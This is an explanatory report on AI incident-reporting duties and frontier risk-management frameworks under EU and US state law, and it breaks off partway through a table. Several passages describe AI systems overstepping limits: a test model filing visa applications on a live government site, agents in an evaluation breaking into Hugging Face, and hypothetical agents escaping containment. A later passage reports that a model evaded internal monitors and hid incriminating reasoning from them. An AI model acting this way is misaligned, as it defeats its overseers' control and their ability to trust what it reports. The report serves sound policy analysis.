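# Requiring AI developers to report serious incidents and risk-management frameworks in biosecurity and cybersecurity

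## What developers would report, and why governments ask

An incident-reporting duty legally requires AI developers to tell a public authority when a powerful AI model has caused serious harm or, under some laws, has behaved in a way that makes such harm more likely. Legislators usually pair it with a requirement that developers write down how they manage the risk of such harm. The EU and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such duties since 2024. They apply to companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. US law calls these companies developers, and EU law calls them providers.

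### A standing policy and an account of one event

A risk-management framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of risk it accepts and what it does when a model reaches a limit. California's statute on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten matters, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it.

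An incident report is much shorter and covers a single event. California's reporting form has four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event arose from the developer's own use of the model.

Incident reports and frameworks belong together because an official can use each to assess the other. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that its model refuses to help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen, and that its monitoring catches within a day any user who bypasses the refusal. Then a report arrives about a user who bypassed it for three weeks. Perhaps the model was more capable than the developer's tests had shown, the monitoring had a gap, or the company never ran the monitoring it had described. Only the last is plainly a breach of the law in California, where a large developer must comply with its own framework. Without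 the framework, an official reading the report couldn't tell whether the event surprised the developer or fell within the risk it had chosen to accept.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain why governments would want both incident reports and risk-management frameworks. Tests before release cover the failures that somebody anticipated, but real use produces others. Still, one incident rarely discredits a framework, since every framework leaves some risk. An absence of reports is even weaker evidence that a framework works, because a developer that monitors badly will find little to report. The four items California requires in an incident report also omit which safeguard failed, which would be the most useful link between the report and the framework.

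### Why biology and computer security

Governments singled out these two fields early. A July 2023 White House fact sheet announcing company commitments named biosecurity and cybersecurity among "the most significant sources of AI risks", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

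Governments also ask for reports because harm can spread quickly. An infectious agent passes from host to host and malicious code from machine to machine, so an inquiry that begins after the first victims appear may not keep up. Many products can also run on one model, and a method of defeating its safeguards may work in all of them. EU law describes a systemic risk as one that can spread in this way, "at scale across the value chain".

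Another reason to ask developers is the evidence they hold. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers screen what users type and what models answer, run slower checks on flagged conversations and periodically review their logs. If somebody tries to design a pathogen with a model's help and gives up, those logs may hold the only trace of the attempt. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because the victims have their own logs. Developers also don't see everything on their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those incidents were service faults, not weapons attempts, but they are a reason not to assume that a developer will notice a problem first. Unlike outsiders, though, developers nearly always have the means to connect an odd event to a particular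 model and reconstruct what the model did.

### The terms that decide what counts

The best-known definition of a serious incident is in *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
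- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) would meet the definition if it damaged a water company's control software beyond repair, permanently stopping the pumps. California's equivalent is the critical safety incident. This covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Even if nobody is harmed, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

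A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a DNA supplier refusing an order for a dangerous sequence that a customer designed with a model's help. Whether an event counts as a near miss or a full incident depends on the definition of an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The department processed none of them. Under the EU's four harms, this was a near miss at most. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, it looks like a full "control incident". That definition depends on whether an agent took significant uninstructed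 actions that compromised its operator's limits, even if they affected no one outside.

Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person, such as a criminal who has it write ransomware. Loss of control occurs when a model, without such a person directing it, acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, an agent might break out of a sealed test network, copy itself to a rented server and keep running after the engineers have cancelled its access. NIST, NSA and CISA separate the two by the source of the instruction. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a loss-of-control incident.

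The distinction affects what California's definition of catastrophic risk covers. The weapons clause applies even when a model just assists a person, but the cyber clause applies only to conduct with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker supervises the model throughout therefore seems to fall outside the cyber clause, however much damage it does.

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including training and testing, before or without releasing it. For example, engineers might let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's research computers. Because outsiders can't observe this use, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it poses. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

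### Which developers the laws cover

A company needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will apply, so legislators have based the rules on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capability or impact is equivalent, and it can change the threshold. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission estimated that training at this scale costs tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies develop such models.

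California set its threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that exceeds this threshold is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The same two figures appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

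All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large ones to publish a framework. A new company with a very large model and few sales would have to report an incident without having published the framework that readers need to understand the report. In New York, it might not be fined for failing to report, because the civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

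The European and American thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but under none of the state laws. California's definition covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, whereas the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

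Computing power is only a proxy for danger and does not measure what a model can do in biology or hacking. A specialised model for designing proteins could fall outside the state laws at any size, because they cover only models designed for general use. California's legislature evidently expected the figures to become outdated, since it required the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year from January 2027.

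### From promises to statutes

In July 2023, before any of these laws took effect, seven US companies agreed to voluntary safeguards brokered by the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to have testers attack their models in areas "such as bio, cyber", and said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They also pledged to share information with government about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*. This pledge was close to incident reporting, but had no form, deadline or named recipient. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

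At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere promised to publish risk-management frameworks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some of the terms, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are demanding. Signatories were to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. On incidents, they promised little beyond working "toward information sharing". They would share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors". The only governments the text names among these are those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, so a country whose citizens only used the models gained no claim to the details.

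Britain was in roughly that position with American developers in 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, argued for UK incident reporting. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane warned that the ministry responsible, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. The government should learn of novel harms, he wrote, "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". He saw three uses for the reports: monitoring how AI causes harm in practice, coordinating a fast response to major incidents and then investigating their causes, and spotting early signs of larger harms. The blind spots he listed included misaligned agents and the detected use of AI in biological weapon development.

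His recommendations were modest. Government should start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build capacity in the ministry, possibly with a pilot database. The paper's headline figure of more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014 comes from news reports and covers deployed AI systems of every kind, so it is almost no guide to how often frontier models contribute to biological or cyber harm. But that lack of data rather supports his case for reporting, since journalists can count only incidents that become public.

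Binding rules followed within about a year. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (EY, 2025). They include a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

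New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version tied incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final one uses California's definition. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's framework requirement does not start until 2028. The California and New York legislatures gave nearly the same reason for acting: the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all disclosed enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

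The United States still has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

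### The decisions in order

Anyone drafting a reporting duty must make six decisions, and it helps to make them in order because the early ones limit the options for the later ones.

1. Documents. The drafter chooses between frameworks, incident reports and both, and decides whether smaller developers owe the same documents as large ones.
2. Trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The EU's four harms all require that something bad has already happened. California's deception clause does not.
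3. Route. A country outside the EU can write duties like the EU's into its own law (mirroring) or require developers to hand over a copy of what they file with the AI Office (forwarding). New York has a domestic version of forwarding: a developer that complies by meeting an equivalent federal standard must send the state its federal incident reports at the same time. California's law has no such clause.
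4. Content. Four items may be enough for a first alert. Officials who have to contain an intrusion or trace a pathogen need a good deal more, and they need different things.
5. Recipient. California chose its emergency services office, New York an office within its financial regulator, and Illinois its emergency management agency together with the attorney general.
6. Enforcement. New York's penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Fines alone may make developers guarded, since a candid report is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. A drafter therefore has to decide whether to add a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some penalties or liability for what it reports promptly and truthfully.

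## Requiring developers to file their risk-management frameworks

The voluntary frameworks that preceded these laws date from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. A filing duty therefore creates few new documents, but it gives an authority a dated text that the developer can't quietly replace and, if legislators draft the duty well, the details that companies leave out of the versions on their websites.

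An official first has to establish which document is the legally required framework, because companies often keep more than one. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) names the Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53, and describes the company's best-known document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. California's law requires a company to follow its statutory framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary document may have no legal force.

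### The parts of a framework

The Frontier Governance Framework covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the same four. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets none for cyberattacks, which the company handles in its compliance framework. An authority that asked only for the voluntary policy, Anthropic's best-known document, would therefore not receive a cyber threshold.

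A capability threshold describes the model abilities that require a developer to strengthen its protections. The table compares the thresholds in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* with those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower | Tier 2: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
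| Biology and chemistry, upper | Tier 3: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons |
| Cyber, lower | Tier 2: the model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None in this policy |
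| Cyber, upper | Tier 3: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | None in this policy |

Both companies measure how much a model helps with biological threats against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's lower threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would seem to add only a little to its predecessor, and perhaps none would ever cross the threshold. Anthropic describes the attackers for its upper threshold as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, trying to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists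 who could help.

Developers then need to test whether a model has these abilities. OpenAI runs automated evaluations that measure proxies, since it can't ask people to build a weapon. A low score can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then turns to expert testers and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

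The two texts differ most in the safeguards they set for each threshold. At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises filters that screen conversations, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security controls against theft. At the upper threshold, it extends protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. OpenAI's document describes what a Tier 3 model can do, but not which safeguards OpenAI must have in place by the time it has one. It lists monitoring, encryption of model weights and other general measures without tying any of them to a tier.

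OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the final decision in-house. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

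### Models that have reached a threshold

OpenAI has already applied these thresholds to released models. It rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). High is the second-highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, below Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity risk.

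GPT-6 Astra then became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI announced the rating on September 1, 2026, and released the model two days later with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

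Anthropic took a different approach to its lower biological threshold. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before the policy required them and expected to need practice in refining them. A regulator should welcome this approach because it avoids a period when a model has a dangerous ability but its safeguards are still being built.

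### What the EU and the American states require

In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice file two documents, a company-wide Framework and a Model Report for a particular model (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code).

The Framework must include measurable risk tiers, a general description of the safeguards needed at each tier, and an estimate of when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The developer must also state in it whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over decisions to proceed. The developer must approve the Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The same five-day deadline applies to every update, which must include a log of what changed and why.

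The Model Report applies the Framework to one model. In it, the developer explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and what would invalidate that reasoning. The developer must include its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read the model's answers as well as its scores. It must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days after that deadline, provided it sends an interim report first. Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss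 undermines their reasoning.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details.

California requires publication instead. Under SB 53, a large developer must post its framework on its website, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not require it to send the full text to the state, so California officials ordinarily read the same version as the public.

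New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a material change. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a published framework and, according to Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the company's framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI supplies to the AI Office. A country that adopted California's rule would get a text that OpenAI already publishes, and would still not know which safeguards the company ties to each tier. The EU's rule alone would give officials that information but leave outside researchers with a summary, or possibly nothing. Legislators can require developers to give the authority the full text and publish a redacted version.

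### What an authority should check

#### Whether the developer can test for the threshold

The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but the published wording leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI's upper cyber threshold depends on a model breaking into "many" hardened systems, with no number given. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls the lower cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the upper one extremely high. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds is challenging.

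OpenAI reached a decision about Astra despite the loose wording of its framework. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and it confirmed the rating on September 1 after more testing. But an outsider couldn't have predicted from the text alone when the company would reach that decision.

An authority should therefore ask for the test behind each threshold and the score at which the developer treats the threshold as reached. OpenAI sets such scores in advance but does not include them in its framework. Anthropic would object to fixing them for long. It dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so often, and it still won't give highly specific detail in advance. This is a fair objection to writing a test into a document that a board revises once a year, but a weaker one to reporting the test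 used on each model, which developers could conveniently do in the EU's separate Model Report.

A second problem arises when a model reaches the top tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra is almost word for word the same as its Tier 3, the highest cyber tier it published in May. Unless the full version held by the AI Office already has a Tier 4, OpenAI needs to write one.

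#### Whether the safeguards were there in time

If a model is Critical, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. By OpenAI's account, agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company says Astra was not involved, but it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements and four days before it declared Astra Critical.

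OpenAI may well have kept its own rule. To find out, an official would need to know when the company settled the Critical standard, which training continued before that date, and who approved it. Public posts don't include those dates. A filing duty could provide them if it required developers to record when they first suspected that a model had reached a threshold, when they confirmed it, and when each safeguard began operating.

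The duty should also cover unreleased models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", in connection with a model circumventing oversight. But thieves could steal an unreleased model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

Officials also need evidence that the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra. For those, OpenAI has to rely on its filters and account monitoring. Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. It also reports that Astra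 is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which those monitors read. A framework that lists monitoring as a safeguard should come with results like these.

#### Whether the developer loosened the rules first

A developer can comply with its own framework by weakening a requirement before it applies. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that its Level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal a model. The policy had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the revision, Anthropic activated Level 3 for Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that anyone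 can copy than through theft. That argument may be right, but the requirement became easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. An authority should ask for the reasoning whenever a developer relaxes a requirement shortly before it applies.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a gain in transparency, and it did introduce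 regular public risk reports, but people could no longer rely on the promise to pause. California's rule on publishing and justifying material changes would apparently not have covered the rewrite, because the policy is voluntary and is not Anthropic's SB 53 framework.

OpenAI's case is less clear. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The threshold did not change between the May and September texts, but comparing them doesn't show whether the safeguards required at that threshold stayed the same.

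Some revisions tighten a framework. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. An authority therefore has to compare the old and new texts clause by clause. The most useful comparison is between the version in force when a developer first suspected that a model was near a threshold and the one in force at release. California's 30-day allowance would let a developer amend its framework, release a model and publish the amendment afterwards. A drafter can prevent this by requiring developers to file any change to a threshold or its safeguards before relying on the change.

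### What reviews of the frameworks have found

METR's comparison of twelve company policies, mostly 2025 versions, finds a common structure of capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on release and some form of accountability. Legislators can therefore require frameworks to cover these topics without asking companies for anything unfamiliar. The study doesn't assess how well companies followed their policies.

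Governments have also tried a standard questionnaire. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, has had a voluntary reporting framework since February 2025. Organisations use it to describe their practices against an international code of conduct. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws preliminary insights from 20 submissions across several sectors and countries, on subjects including risk management, governance and safety research. Common questions make the answers easier to compare than twelve documents that are each structured differently. But because the organisations volunteered and described their own practices, their answers are poor evidence about companies that didn't take part, or about whether anyone follows the practices described.

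Few governments are ready to check the frameworks that developers would file. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had reasonable institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy models, and the same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample isn't representative, and public documents may miss confidential work, but the findings still suggest that many authorities would receive frameworks before they had staff who could assess them.

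### Paperwork, audits and enforcement

A filing duty can add paperwork without improving safety much. Developers write the thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results, and a law that holds them to their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. There are already signs of this. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and says that its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. Anthropic divides its documents along similar lines, so both companies make their more ambitious commitments in the documents with weaker legal standing.

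Supporters argue that a filed commitment, even a modest one, can be audited and enforced. Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53, argued that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and governments check their claims. California still has choices to make in implementing the law, including how detailed the frameworks must be.

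That choice will determine how much an audit can achieve. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor on those terms could confirm that the right people signed a risk report without checking whether its conclusions were sound. Illinois's audits could have the same limit if the frameworks contain little besides procedures. If a framework specifies a test, a score and the safeguards required at that score, an auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and put the safeguards in place.

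Audits can't settle whether a threshold is set at the right level, because a developer can follow its framework perfectly even if the framework permits too much. SB 53 and the Code both leave the choice of threshold largely to the developer, although under the Code the AI Office receives the developer's reasoning. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed that governments require testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators and continuing disclosure, which would give officials more material for challenging a threshold. A country that does not yet have people able to make that challenge can still require the parts of a framework that take less expertise to check. For every biological and cyber threshold, these are the test, the score that counts as reaching it, the safeguards required at that point, the person who decides, and a dated record of every change.

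## What the EU requires after a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, which must keep it confidential. The clause doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides those details.

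A developer has to keep records that it may need if an incident occurs. According to the Code's preamble, the relevant information is often dispersed, and systems may have overwritten it by the time the developer learns of an incident. For example, a company that deleted its conversation logs after a week could not reconstruct how a user had obtained instructions for a toxin a month earlier.

### Which events count

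Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the four harms described earlier, and the link to the harm can be indirect. If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and a patient died because the resulting attack stopped surgery, the death could count even though the model never connected to the hospital's network.

The definition does not fit models well. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, meaning a finished product, whereas Article 55 applies to developers of the models inside such products. The definition also has no category for computer break-ins. Commitment 9 adds one, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks, theft of model weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

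This addition is open to dispute because, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions override any conflicting reading. A developer could argue that a breach causing none of the four harms isn't a serious incident. An official could reply that the Code would hardly set a deadline for reporting breaches if nobody had to report them. The official's reading seems better, but a country writing its own law could avoid the dispute by including breaches in its definition of a serious incident.

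Official guidance doesn't settle how severe an event must be to require a report. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and expressly leaves out the duty for general-purpose models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes the law as not entirely clear on this point. OpenAI reported one of its 2026 incidents but not others, and the article suggests it may be reading the duty narrowly.

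### The deadlines and what starts them

The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

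The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If an attack permanently disables part of a power grid on June 1, and investigators show the developer on June 20 that the attackers used its model, the developer has until June 22 to report. It can't wait for proof, because the duty also applies when it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". Commitment 9 doesn't specify whether suspicion alone starts the reporting period, but a cautious developer would assume that it does.

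The reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, which favours companies that don't look for incidents. Commitment 9 partly corrects for this by requiring developers to search for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Developers must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report an incident to the developer or the authorities.

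These deadlines suit cyber incidents better than biological ones. A developer must report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has used them. No equivalent category covers a dangerous biological event that has not yet hurt anyone. If a person falls seriously ill from a pathogen made with a model's help, the developer has 15 days to report it, or ten if the person dies. An infection that passes to new people every three or four days could go through about four rounds of transmission in 15 days. The Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" should make most reports arrive sooner, but an official could not easily prove that a report on day 14 was late.

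After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It can cover several similar incidents in one series of reports if it meets the deadlines for the first incident. It must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later.

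### What the report must contain

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, with fields that match Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. There are nine items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimate of them;
2. the harm, and the victim or group affected;
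3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or that somebody bypassed;
9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

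The initial report must cover the first seven items. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it must record that, so officials can tell whether a fact is unknown or was deliberately left out. The root cause and near-miss patterns can be added in updates but must be in the final report.

The root cause analysis is the biggest improvement on California's four-item form because it identifies the safeguard that failed. Near-miss data can show whether the developer had warning of the failure. For example, ten blocked attempts to get the same instructions in the month before a successful one would suggest that it did.

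The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form lacks the clear field one would expect for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), handles this better because it has a separate entry for final reports on incidents that turn out not to be reportable, where the company explains why. This makes it easier to report a suspected incident and correct the record later.

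Signatories to the Code recognise that filing a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but nothing in Commitment 9 stops an authority from using the report against the developer. act legal compares the principle with the EU's rules on notifying data breaches, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

### An example: stolen model weights

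In this hypothetical example, thieves steal a model's weights from a developer that has signed the Code. The model is on sale in the EU. All dates except the last are in 2027.

| Date | Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Thieves use an employee's password to copy the weights | Nothing yet, because it doesn't know |
| March 1 | An engineer notices a very large transfer but can't tell what was in it | Investigate and keep the logs |
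| March 3 | Engineers match the transfer to the weights | Start counting the five days |
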